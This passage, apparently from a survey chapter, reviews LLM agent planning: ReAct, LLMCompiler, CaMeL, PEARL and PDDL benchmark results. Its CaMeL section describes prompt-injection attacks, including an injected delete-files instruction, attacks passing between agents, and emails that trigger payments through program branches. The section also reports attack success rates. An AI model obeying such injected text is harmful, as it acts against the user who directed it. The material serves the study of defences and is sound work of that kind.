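| GPT-4o mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 |

GPT-4o solved 31 of the 40 tasks offline with chain-of-thought prompting and 16 online with ReAct. The 95% confidence intervals, 65–90% and 25–55%, do not overlap. ReAct also used far more tokens, averaging 25,600 per episode against 1,500 for direct prompting.

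Most online failures happened because the agent tried an impossible action, which ended about two-thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks under every architecture. Querying the state first would have exposed many of these mistakes, but the agents did so before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the episodes in which they acted at all, they never queried the state. An episode contained an average of 5.8 actions and 0.5 state queries.

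This explains why the agents gained nothing from being online, but not why they did worse than offline planners, which cannot query anything. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the agents did worse because they committed to actions before they had a complete plan. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly. All three architectures built on ReAct's pattern of one call at a time, so none had to write the whole plan before its first action, as the agent in the proof does.

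Adding a critic or Reflexion to ReAct did not improve its success rate for any model. The critic left the share of episodes with impossible actions almost unchanged, at 66% compared with 67% without it. Each proposal it rejected counted towards the maximum number of calls, and 15% of its episodes on solvable tasks ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for ReAct alone. The critic saw the same history as the agent and could not query the state, so it was unlikely to catch an error that the agent had missed. The result for Reflexion is less informative. Lessons about malformed calls may teach an agent the right format for a command, but most episodes failed for a different reason, at a point when a lesson came too late to help.

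The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 were offline attempts at a single task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 episodes. On impossible tasks, the online agents usually kept going until a forbidden action stopped them.

The offline strategies did not clearly differ either. Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's success rate by 20 points over direct prompting, but with 40 tasks and this many comparisons, a difference had to be at least 25 points to be statistically significant. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as direct prompting and lowered the success rate of three of the four models.

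### How far the result reaches

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are old models as of October 2026, and neither is a reasoning model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose them because the inventors of these strategies and architectures had designed them for such models. The figures are weak evidence of how a current model would score, but they do show that a model can run in a loop with access to the state and still not check it.

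The researchers ran each configuration once. The confidence intervals therefore reflect variation between tasks but not between repeated runs of the same task.

The rule about impossible actions matters more. It makes sense for a hospital or a power switch, where some mistakes are final, but many tools return an error message instead. A coding agent that tries to open a missing file can read the error and look elsewhere. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that only reporting impossible actions would favour the online agents. They suggest placing a validator in front of the environment so that these mistakes are no longer fatal, but they did not test whether the agents would then recover. Another unusual restriction is that the environment returns only an acknowledgement after each action. In ALFWorld, by contrast, an agent that walks to a cabinet is shown what is on it without having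 to ask.

Göbel and colleagues had already tested a more forgiving version in March 2026. They gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 a set of 102 block-stacking problems in a simulator, with 180 seconds for each. Working step by step, the model saw the new state after every action and could start again at any point. It solved 68 problems (66.7%). When it instead wrote complete plans, which a validator checked, and tried again after each invalid plan, it solved 65 (63.7%). A classical planner solved 87.

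So planning online no longer did worse once mistakes were no longer fatal, but it showed little advantage. A difference of three problems, from one run of each method, could easily be chance, and the step-by-step method used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. It also failed in a new way. In six cases the model gave up because it judged the problem unsolvable, and in four of those the other method found a valid plan.

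Göbel and colleagues suggest that the feedback was too weak. After each step, the simulator confirmed that the action had worked and returned the new state, but did not show whether the agent was any closer to the goal. A failing test gives a coding agent much more specific feedback. They propose adding an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, which would directly test this explanation.

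### Newer models

Some of the failures in the October test look easier to train away than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave eleven open models 1,040 questions about planning problems, with and without written reasoning. They then looked for the smallest number of underlying abilities that would account for the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities fitted best, with the probability of a correct answer given by

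p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other.

The first ability is answering questions about single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what state it leads to. It improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second is answering questions about what can be reached at all, where model size and reasoning helped much less. Asking the models to explore the states systematically and keep notes in files didn't help much either. If the pattern holds for agents, reasoning models should attempt fewer impossible actions but may still fail to notice that a goal is unreachable. However, the questions were offline and the largest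 models had 27 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to much larger frontier models.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) compares the two ways of acting when some facts are hidden, using the newer models Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. In one of its two games, the agent knows which of nine rooms contains a coin but not how the rooms connect. A ReAct-style agent relied only on connections it had seen and extended its plan as it explored. The alternative was to guess the missing connections, plan a full route to the coin, and replan whenever a move failed. A failed move returned an error message but did not end the game.

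The two approaches found the coin about equally often. The ReAct-style agent made far fewer failed moves but generally called the model more often. Without any information about the likely layout, guessing a whole plan saved only a few calls. When the researchers supplied statistics, for example that one room lies west of another 83% of the time, the whole-plan agents needed around 40% fewer calls than the step-by-step agents. This comparison somewhat favors the whole-plan agents, because the statistics were exactly right for the test problems and the step-by-step agents did not receive them.

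Acting step by step was thus safer here, whereas in the test by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues it led to more failures than planning ahead. The results probably differ largely because the agents knew different things. In the earlier test, the task description contained every fact a planner needed, so an agent could make a complete plan without guessing. Here the connections were hidden, so a complete plan was largely guesswork, and each move revealed something the agent could not have worked out in advance.

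Huang, Cao and colleagues recommend step-by-step planning where a failed action has serious consequences or can't be undone, and complete plans where the agent has reliable background knowledge and can easily undo its mistakes. On the train errand, an agent could safely guess when searching, but not when buying a non-refundable ticket. They also tried a mixture, where the agent began with complete plans and switched to small steps after a set number of failures. When the model wrote the plans itself, the mixture reduced failed moves while using nearly as few calls as planning everything ahead.

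## LLMCompiler and CaMeL: writing the plan before acting

A ReAct agent calls the model again after every observation, even when the next step was obvious from the start. If a question needs facts about two film directors, the agent looks up the first, reads the result, and only then looks up the second. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMCompiler, a system designed to save time and money. The model writes all the calls at once, and ordinary software runs them. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind used a similar arrangement for security in CaMeL.

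### A plan as a graph of tool calls

In LLMCompiler, a language model acts as the *planner*, which takes the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a numbered list of tool calls. When a call needs the result of an earlier one, the planner writes a placeholder, such as `$1` for the output of call 1. The placeholders turn the list into a *directed acyclic graph*, in which each call points to the calls it depends on and no call depends on itself, even indirectly.

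Kim and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. Tasks 1 and 2 search for the two values, and task 3 is a calculation using `$1` and `$2`, the placeholders for their results. A queue, the *task fetching unit*, waits until a task's inputs are ready, replaces any placeholders with actual values, and releases the task. The *executor* runs all released tasks in parallel, starting with the two searches. Once every task has finished, the model reads the results and writes the answer. The planner can also send out each task as it writes it, so the first searches can start before the plan is complete.

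The train errand could look like this as a graph (the tools are invented, as before):

```
$1 = search_trains(from="Paris", to="London", date="2026-10-16")
$2 = get_fare_terms(fare="all")
$3 = cheapest_refundable(trains=$1, terms=$2)
$4 = add_event(title="Train to London", start=$3)
```

Tasks 1 and 2 don't depend on each other, so they run at the same time. Task 3 is a few lines of ordinary code that runs after both finish. The ReAct agent in the previous section called the model five times, once for each of its four tool calls and once for the closing message. LLMCompiler would call it twice, once for the plan and once for the answer. If the errand took 20 tool calls, ReAct would need 21 model calls and LLMCompiler would still need two.

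But with the timetable from the previous section, this plan puts the wrong train in the calendar. The first search lists only the lowest fare on each train, so task 3 can find only one refundable fare, €140 on the 15:10. The ReAct agent found one at €118 because it searched again after reading the fare terms. In the graph, `add_event` runs before the model sees any results. The planner could have avoided this by adding `refundable=true` to the first search, but it had little reason to do so unless the tool description mentioned the missing fares.

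After the tasks finish, LLMCompiler can also replan by sending the results back to the planner, which writes a new graph. Kim and colleagues suggest that a plan can include a simple if-else choice from the start, but that replanning may be better for more complex branching. For the train errand, the planner would have to leave `add_event` out of the first graph so that the model could look at the fares before anything changed. If deciding to replan took a separate model call, the total would be four, only one fewer than ReAct.

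### Speed, cost and accuracy

Kim and colleagues compared LLMCompiler with ReAct on three sets of questions, using GPT-3.5 Turbo for the first two and GPT-4 Turbo for the third. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Questions | ReAct accuracy | LLMCompiler accuracy | Times faster | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, comparing two things | 62.5 | 62.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Film recommendation | 72.5 | 77.1 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
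| ParallelQA | 89.1 | 89.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The gains were largest for film recommendations because each question needs eight independent searches, compared with two for HotpotQA. ParallelQA is a set of 113 questions the researchers wrote to combine searches with calculations that depend on the results. LLMCompiler cost less than ReAct mainly because ReAct sends its growing history with every call. On film recommendations, ReAct used about 20,000 input tokens per question, and LLMCompiler used 2,800.

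Planning ahead made little difference to accuracy on two of the three sets. It helped more with LLaMA-2 70B, a weaker open model, whose accuracy on ParallelQA rose from 59.6% to 68.1%. With ReAct, that model repeated earlier calls in about a fifth of the examples, and a fixed list of tasks prevents that kind of loop.

On the WebShop shopping site, GPT-4's success rate rose from 35.2% with ReAct to 55.6% with LLMCompiler, but each purchase took 26.7 seconds instead of 19.9. The higher success rate here seems to come from looking at more products. LLMCompiler had a tool that opened all ten search results, while ReAct tended to choose a product before seeing enough alternatives. A step-by-step agent with the same tool might have done as well.

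These results are for 2023 models, and the speed argument for planning first was already weakening when Kim and colleagues made it, because OpenAI had just added parallel tool calls to its models. These let a model request several calls in one turn, read all the results, and then decide the next step. In the same tests, this was 1.6 times faster than ReAct on HotpotQA and 2.8 times faster on film recommendations. An agent can therefore get much of the benefit of parallel execution without committing to a complete plan.

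### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

In a *prompt injection*, someone puts instructions in text that a tool will return, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. ReAct is vulnerable to this because every observation enters the model's context.

Many defences train the model to ignore such instructions, or filter and mark the text before the model reads it. These defences generally depend on learned behaviour and give no firm guarantee, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a defence named PIGuard on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard stopped every attack from a fixed set, but newly generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time, and the model's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

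CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, restricts what untrusted text can affect. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces its basic structure to Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. The *privileged model* receives the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives what the tools return. The *quarantined model* reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The program calls it like a function to extract specific information. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each result in a variable.

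Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a group chat and tell him about a meeting. The privileged model might write this program, adapted from an example by Nikolaou and colleagues:

```
chat = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", chat, type=EmailAddress)
send_message(to=address, text="Meeting at 3pm")
```

If the chat contains an injected instruction to delete files, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't delete anything because the program has no call that deletes files. The privileged model could have written such a call, but it never reads the chat. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property *control-flow integrity*, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

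The injected text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore gives every value tags, called *capabilities*, that record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so `address` carries the tag of the chat. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a short function that checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or blocks the call.

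Someone has to write these policies, and the choices can be awkward. A rule against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would stop the attack, but it would also block the user's legitimate request, since Bob's address is in the chat. Requiring the user to confirm the address would stop the attack and allow the request, but it would interrupt the user. The tags can also overstate how far untrusted data has spread, as they do in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of such agents that includes a version of CaMeL.

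### Security and its cost

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that CaMeL cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to nearly zero and still completed a high share of the tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent passes parts of each task to others. They switched off all security policies, so any protection came from separating the two models. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, out of 949 for each model and arrangement.

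| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate data channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all succeeded when one agent included untrusted text in its instructions to another. The second agent treated those instructions as the user's and passed them to its privileged model. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by making agents send instructions and data separately and using an interpreter to keep tool outputs out of the instructions.

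They measured how CaMeL affects success rates without attacks on 112 industrial tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate data channel reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. Tasks are harder under CaMeL partly because the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers had to add the exact output format to every tool's description because the original descriptions left it out.

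For the strongest models, CaMeL prevented very few attacks in the benchmark and made ordinary tasks noticeably less likely to succeed. That is a reason to leave it out, but only if the benchmark's attacks resemble the ones an agent will meet. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's zero successful attacks as immunity, since in large-scale tests, attacks adapted to their targets succeeded against every frontier model included. CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on how persuasive an attack is, which matters most when a single successful attack would do serious harm.

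The guarantee has limits even when CaMeL works as designed. If a website lists a false train price, the program may choose the wrong train, because a tag records where a price came from, not whether it is true. Untrusted data can also decide which branch of a program runs. For example, when a user asks an agent to pay an invoice if an email describes it as overdue, the email's sender can trigger the payment without adding a call to the program, unless a policy blocks it. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers no protection if the user copies a malicious instruction into it.

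### Checking a fixed plan

A complete program allows checks that are impossible when the agent chooses its actions one at a time. CaMeL, however, applies its policies only when the program reaches a tool call, and by then the agent may have spent an hour on a task it cannot finish. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose rules require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omitted the approval step, CaMeL would detect the omission only at the end of a long investigation.

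CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, examines the program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and searches the possible paths through them for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which repairs the plan. The conversion treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so CaMeLoT may reject a program that would be safe in practice.

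### What a fixed plan cannot use

AgentDojo tests the strengths of a fixed plan much more than its weaknesses. According to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan during execution. The benchmark also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, which are common elsewhere. For example, a shop's checkout page may have an instruction to log in first. A ReAct agent can read the instruction and log in, but CaMeL's privileged model never receives it, so the program fails unless it already contains a login step.

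A planner can add branches for such cases, but the program grows quickly. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL-style plans for operating a computer averaged 213 lines of code, with 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo plans. Even the longer programs covered only situations the planner had anticipated.

LLMCompiler's replanning would solve the login problem, but it would also undo CaMeL's protection, because it sends tool results that may contain injected instructions back to the planner. Useful information about the task and an attacker's text both come in tool results, so a system that stops one from changing the plan also tends to stop the other.

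When security matters less, a system can keep its plan until a precondition fails or new evidence arrives, an approach Nowaczyk takes from older agent research. An agent that reconsiders its plan often is responsive but unpredictable, while one that reconsiders too rarely keeps following a plan that no longer fits the situation. How often it should reconsider depends on how well models plan in advance and how well they react to surprises.

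### Whole plans and next steps

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities in twelve models, the newest from late 2025. The benchmark has 4,209 cases, drawn mostly from existing collections of agent tasks. In the whole-plan cases, a model had to write every tool call before seeing any results. In the next-step cases, it received a record of earlier actions and results and had to supply the next one, two or three actions. A language model judged the answers, using reference solutions as a guide.

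Sun and colleagues also added two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six models. The last two columns show the change in percentage points with the extra tools, which they measured on smaller sets of cases.

| Model | Whole plan | Next steps | Extra tools, whole plan | Extra tools, next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | −22.0 | −6.7 |
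| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 | −7.3 | +2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 | −12.3 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 66.6 | −13.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8 | 60.2 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 | −5.3 | −3.7 |

All twelve models did better on next steps than on whole plans, but a step-by-step agent would not necessarily complete more tasks. A next-step answer covers at most three actions, and an agent has to get many such answers right. If it chose each action correctly 80% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would finish only 33% of five-step tasks (0.8⁵). GPT-5's 74.5% on complete plans is impressive by comparison. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, though, so their success rate would be higher than 33%.

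The weaker models had much more trouble with whole plans, which suggests that planning everything in advance became practical only recently. Even for the strongest models, extra tools hurt whole plans more than next steps. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the number of choices in a plan, since each additional call is another chance to pick the wrong tool and spoil the steps that depend on it. Designers of plan-first systems should therefore give the planner a short list of relevant tools.

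They also replaced the output of an important tool with an error in 300 next-step cases and made a substitute available. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78% of cases and GPT-5 in 76%, but GPT-4o in only 42%. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the broken tool again in 24% of cases. This experiment has no whole-plan version because a model that has already written its entire plan cannot respond to an error. A plan-first system would need a branch for the failure or a way to replan.

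A planner should also refuse when no plan can work. Sun and colleagues made the task impossible in 400 cases, for example by removing a necessary tool or leaving out essential information. GPT-5 refused 75% of the tasks with a missing tool but only 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and 19%, respectively. An agent that works step by step may discover that information is missing when it looks for it, whereas a fixed plan built on a guess can run to the end without an error.

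Review helped whole plans more than next steps. When six open models criticised and rewrote their own answers using a list of common errors, their scores on whole plans rose by 13 to 29 percentage points. None improved on next steps, and one model's score fell by 17 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models overcorrected decisions that were already sound. The next-step result fits the October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, in which a critic did not help agents that chose one action at a time.

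Sun and colleagues tested whether better plans led to better actions by running three models on 200 tasks from each of two simulated environments: ToolSandbox, which scores how closely an agent's actions match a reference, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The agents acted directly, wrote a plan first, or wrote a plan and revised it after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | ToolSandbox: direct | Plan first | Revised plan | τ²-bench: direct | Plan first | Revised plan |
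|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Writing a plan helped in five of the six comparisons, though often by very little, and revising it helped in all six. The criticism came from a model that was stronger than any of the three agents and had reference material it was told not to leak. A company running an agent on new tasks has no such material, so it should probably expect a smaller improvement.

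### Do agents follow the plans they receive?

When a plan is text in the model's input, no program forces the agent to follow it. Researchers often test a plan's influence by removing it and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) shows how this test can mislead.

They selected 160 tasks from customer-service simulations and AgentDojo in which the agent could usefully read either of two records first, A or B. They wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which record came first, and compared both with having no plan. If p(A) is the probability that the agent reads A first, there are two ways to measure the plan's effect:

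- Switching: p(A) with the A-first plan − p(A) with the B-first plan
- Removal: p(A) with the A-first plan − p(A) with no plan

In the retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna read A first 90.9% of the time with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan, and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Switching from the A-first plan to the B-first plan lowered the rate by 91 percentage points. Removing the A-first plan lowered it by only 6 points because the model usually chose A anyway, so that comparison understates how much the model used the plan.

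Even that preference depended partly on the order of the records. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of records in a customer's account, the probability of reading A first without a plan fell by 63 to 98 points, depending on the model and type of task. The effect of switching plans stayed between 97 and 100 points. An experiment that only removed the plan could therefore show a large effect or almost none, depending on how the database sorted its records.

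Following a plan closely did not make the agents more successful. In 1,080 complete runs on 40 tasks, plans changed the success rate by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points. For the customer-service tasks, every confidence interval for the change included zero. The largest drop was on twelve AgentDojo tasks, where Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in every run without a plan and in 80.6% of runs with the B-first plan. On airline tasks, plans made the same model use about 50% more tokens without a clear gain in success.

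These plans mostly changed the order of two equally acceptable steps, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. A plan that contained information the agent lacked might help much more. But the results do mean that an agent following a plan is poor evidence that the plan is good. If an agent follows nearly any plan it receives, the planner's quality matters more.

### PEARL: training a separate planner

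In *PEARL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model specifically to plan. Their planner fixes the complete sequence of steps in advance, giving each a short description and the name of a tool. A second model, the executor, fills in the arguments for each call, using earlier results. Before starting on any tasks, the executor practises with every tool for up to ten rounds and saves examples of calls that worked.

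The planner learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward depends on how many of its tools match a reference plan with m steps:

R = (number of positions with the same tool as the reference plan) / m

For each question, the planner writes several plans, and training compares each plan's reward with the group's average. If four plans receive 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5. Training then makes the first plan more likely and the last one less likely, and leaves the other two about as likely as before.

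Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that solved 9.8% of tasks on ToolHop, a benchmark of questions that take about four tool calls each. Training it to imitate correct solutions raised this to 46.2%, and PEARL reached 56.5%. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, scored 49.0%. PEARL and GPT-4o performed about equally on 100 tasks from T-Eval, another benchmark, solving 77 and 76 respectively.

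PEARL's success rate on ToolHop fell to 23.4% when the planner received a reward only for a correct final answer, and to 33.9% without the practice rounds. Removing the practice rounds also raised the share of tool calls that produced an error from 3.8% to 24.1%, so even a well-trained planner depended heavily on an executor that knew how to use the tools.

The planner also helped other executors. With its plans, GPT-4o's success rate on ToolHop rose from 49.0% to 55.5%, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 45.5% to 51.0%. This is better evidence for a separate planner than PEARL's overall score, because the executors stayed the same. Still, the planner had trained on ToolHop and the executors had not, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with that benchmark.

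Wang and colleagues write that the reward penalises plans that are too long, but under their formula a perfect plan followed by three unnecessary steps still scores 1. One unnecessary step at the beginning moves every later tool out of position and can reduce the score to zero, even if the plan works. A plan also loses marks if it uses two different search tools in the opposite order from the reference, although LLMCompiler would run both searches at once. A validator that checked each action against the state would accept either order.

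## Planning-competition tests: how good are a model's own plans?

PEARL's reward compared each plan with a reference list, so it could give a working plan a low score. Planning researchers avoid this by writing the task in PDDL and checking the plan with a validator. The standard validator is VAL, a tool from the International Planning Competition, where research groups compare classical planners. Researchers have checked language models' plans this way since 2022. Early results suggested that the models could barely plan, but the best ones now solve about as many competition tasks as prize-winning planners.

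### Stacking blocks

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned competition tasks into prompts for language models. One domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges coloured blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The prompt gives these rules, the starting position and the goal, and a program translates the model's answer back into PDDL for checking.

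In one task, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow to the table, moved red to the table, and put orange on red, which took six actions. The validator accepted the plan, although four actions would have been enough because red didn't need to move. PlanBench has separate tests for finding an optimal plan, judging whether a given plan would work, and replanning after an unexpected change. The dispute has mostly been about the easier task of finding any valid plan.

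*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, the best model tested, produced valid plans for about 12% of tasks, averaged across domains. That average appears to include the disguised tasks described below, because GPT-4 did better on the ordinary ones, solving 34% of 600 Blocksworld tasks and 14% of 200 delivery tasks with one worked example in the prompt. The Blocksworld tasks had only three to five blocks, and 39 of the 50 people who each tried one found a valid plan.

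GPT-4's mistakes went beyond occasional illegal moves. About 39% of its Blocksworld plans failed to reach the goal even under a far more lenient check, in which actions had no preconditions and never made a fact false.

### Changing the names

Blocksworld is one of the most popular examples in planning research, so a model's training data may include many solved puzzles. To find out how much that mattered, Valmeekam and colleagues changed the names in the tasks but kept the rules the same. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and "on the table" became "planet". Another version used random strings. Drew McDermott had introduced this kind of renaming to the planning competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not depend on knowing the domain.

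Renaming does not change the planning task ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩ from the first section. Every state and action has an exact counterpart, so swapping the names in a valid plan gives a valid plan for the disguised task. A classical planner uses only the preconditions and effects, so it performs the same on both versions. A model that relies on what people usually write about stacking blocks can no longer use that knowledge.

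Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 tasks when they used their ordinary names, one when the names were misleading and none when the names were random. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes came from pattern matching rather than reasoning.

The drop alone doesn't prove that. Ordinary names also make a problem easier to think about, and people might do worse too if the actions were called "attack" and "feast". The researchers tested people only on the ordinary version. Better evidence came from Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, who told GPT-4 how to translate the disguised names back. If it could combine translating with planning, its score should have returned to roughly the ordinary level, but it reached only 10%.

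### o1: the first large improvement

By the summer of 2024, the best language model on Blocksworld solved 63% of the tasks, but no model solved 5% when the tasks used the misleading names. In September, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The table compares it with older models when the prompt had no worked example. The figures are the rounded percentages of plans that were valid.

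| Tasks | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 35 | 63 | 98 |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | <1 | <1 | 53 |
| Blocksworld, random names | 0 | – | 37 |
| Logistics | 8 | – | 94 |
| Logistics, random names | – | – | 52 |

o1-preview solved 37% of the tasks written in random strings, which suggests it was not only recalling published puzzles. But its success rate fell by more than half when the names changed, and it did poorly on longer problems. It solved 24% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld tasks that had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. Most of the tasks it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

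*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Sokoban is harder because the player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the goal unreachable. The model solved 13% of 55 puzzles.

The model also had trouble recognising impossible goals. The researchers took 100 Blocksworld tasks and added to each a condition that no plan could satisfy. The model recognised 27 as impossible and wrote complete plans for 54. With random names, it recognised 16% of the impossible tasks and declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

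A hundred tasks cost about $42 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved every task in the table in a fraction of a second on a personal computer. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had limited how much reasoning o1-preview could write, which may have lowered both its scores and its cost. They proposed having such models suggest plans and an external program check them, an arrangement the next section covers.

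### Frontier models against competition winners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test, which they have since updated with 2026 models. They took eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, up to 477.

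Each model received the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline in tests of language models, and the other two had each won a track of the 2023 competition. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

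| Model or planner | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

These results contradict the claim that language models cannot plan, which was a fair summary of the evidence in 2023. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three tasks of the best classical planner, while GPT-4.1 solved none. Critics are still right that language models lack the guarantees of a correctly built classical planner, which returns a valid plan or none. A language model can return an invalid plan, so Corrêa and colleagues needed VAL to check the plans.

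Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead of 11 tasks is less impressive because it depends on the mix of domains. The next table shows the number of tasks solved in each domain, out of 45.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: stack blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a floor pattern | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
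| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: collect samples and images | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner, but 25 fewer in the other six domains combined. The classical planners also have different strengths from one another. Running all three of them on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks, more than any of the models solved.

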